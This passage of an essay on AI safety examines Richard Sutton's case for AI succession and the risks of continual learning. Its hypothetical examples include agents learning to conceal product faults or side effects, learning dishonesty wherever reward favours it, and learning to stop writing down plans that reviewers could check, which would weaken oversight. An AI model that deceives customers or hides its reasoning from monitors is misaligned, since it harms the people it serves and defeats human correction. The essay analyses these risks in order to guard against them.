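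Sutton could meet most of the criticism by stating his forecast conditionally. He could say, for example, that succession is likely unless governments and companies agree to prevent it. He would still be expressing his pessimism about such an agreement, but listeners would also learn what could change the outcome. His old estimate of 90 percent for human-level AI already allowed for failure in this way. A conditional forecast would not answer the charge of collaborationism, though, because Sutton does want people to welcome succession.

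### When the weights keep changing

A society that wanted to tell good successors from bad ones would need reliable ways to examine them. Many of today's methods were developed for language models, and they work partly because people use the same weights the developers tested. Continual learning changes the weights after testing, so this match is no longer assured.

Before releasing a model, developers give it thousands of tasks, including some that give it a chance to cheat or to help with a crime. The results apply to every copy because the copies are identical. Copies that kept learning while working for different customers would soon differ. If 20 out of 10,000 gradually became dangerous, inspectors who tested 100 at random would have only about an 18 percent chance of including any of the 20. They would also have to keep repeating the tests as the copies changed.

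Sutton told Patel that copies of an agent should share what they learn. Sharing might make testing easier by keeping the copies more alike, but it could also spread one agent's bad habit to all the others. Sutton also pointed out that what a language model holds in its context window, the text it can see at the moment, would go straight into a continual learner's weights, where it would last much longer. It would be harder to inspect and remove there than in a file of notes, because nobody can yet reliably find and delete one lesson among billions of weights.

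Developers also read the reasoning that language models write before they answer. This helps only if the reasoning reflects what the model will do, and Google's accidental penalty is a warning that training can weaken that connection. The makers of a fixed model can try to keep such penalties out of its training, and after release no further training can change how it writes. A continual learner could face them for as long as it is in use. Each time a user read its plan and gave it a low rating, the model might learn to drop the plan or to stop writing such plans down.

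Catastrophic forgetting could also erase the decency that language models pick up from human writing. Sutton's remedy of very small step sizes might protect that decency along with everything else a model has learned, but it would also protect bad habits from correction.

Sutton made a remark to Patel that is more worrying for safety, although he was talking about learning in general. He thinks nothing in the usual training method makes a network apply a lesson well to new situations. When networks do this well, he said, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Patel disagreed, pointing to coding agents whose designs programmers increasingly like.

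If Sutton is right, an agent that learned from its own experience would keep learning after researchers stopped adjusting it. Suppose it sells used cars and discovers that customers buy more when it does not mention a fault. It might apply that lesson only to cars, or it might also stop mentioning side effects when it sells medicine. By Sutton's account, current algorithms do not ensure that it would choose the better generalisation.

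Continual learning could also make some faults easier to repair, because people could correct an agent as soon as they noticed a problem instead of waiting for its makers to release a new version. The exceptions Byrnes identified would remain.

### Adding experience to language models

If developers build continual learning on top of language models, as Patel expects, much of today's safety work should carry over. Such an agent would start with values drawn from human text and would at first reason in English. Developers could also keep most of the benefits of testing by collecting the experience of many copies, training an update on it, and testing the update before releasing it to everyone. If something went wrong, they could return to the previous version. A company that updates its model from many users at once, as Cursor's makers do, could examine each update before releasing it.

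An assistant that learned in batches would learn more slowly, but it could still use urgent facts immediately. If it found out at noon that its user was allergic to nuts, it could write this in a file and check the file before ordering dinner. This would probably be good enough for most customers, but it would conflict with the Alberta Plan, whose rule of temporal uniformity allows no separate period of training and inspection. The choice between batch and continual learning would matter a great deal for safety, even if both kinds of agent were equally capable.

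Starting with a language model would not determine whether the agent keeps the model's values. Sutton told Patel that prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about something the agent can later check. Reinforcement learning makes this possible because reward shows whether an action was good. This works well for a belief about which bridge is open. But if honesty is also an initial belief for the agent to check against its reward, the agent will learn to be dishonest wherever dishonesty earns more reward, and Byrnes's problem will return.

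A successor could pass every test when people handed over power, and its values could still change later. Some supporters of handover want them to keep changing. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. If such a system had a 1 percent chance each year of its values going permanently bad, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of still being good after a century. A 90 percent chance would require a yearly risk of roughly 0.1 percent.

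Sutton might not regard every such change as a loss. He told Patel that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents, and some of those changes have been great improvements. But when a human generation goes wrong, others can argue with it, vote against it and eventually outlive it. People who had given all their power to an AI that did not age could still argue with it but would have no other way to correct it.
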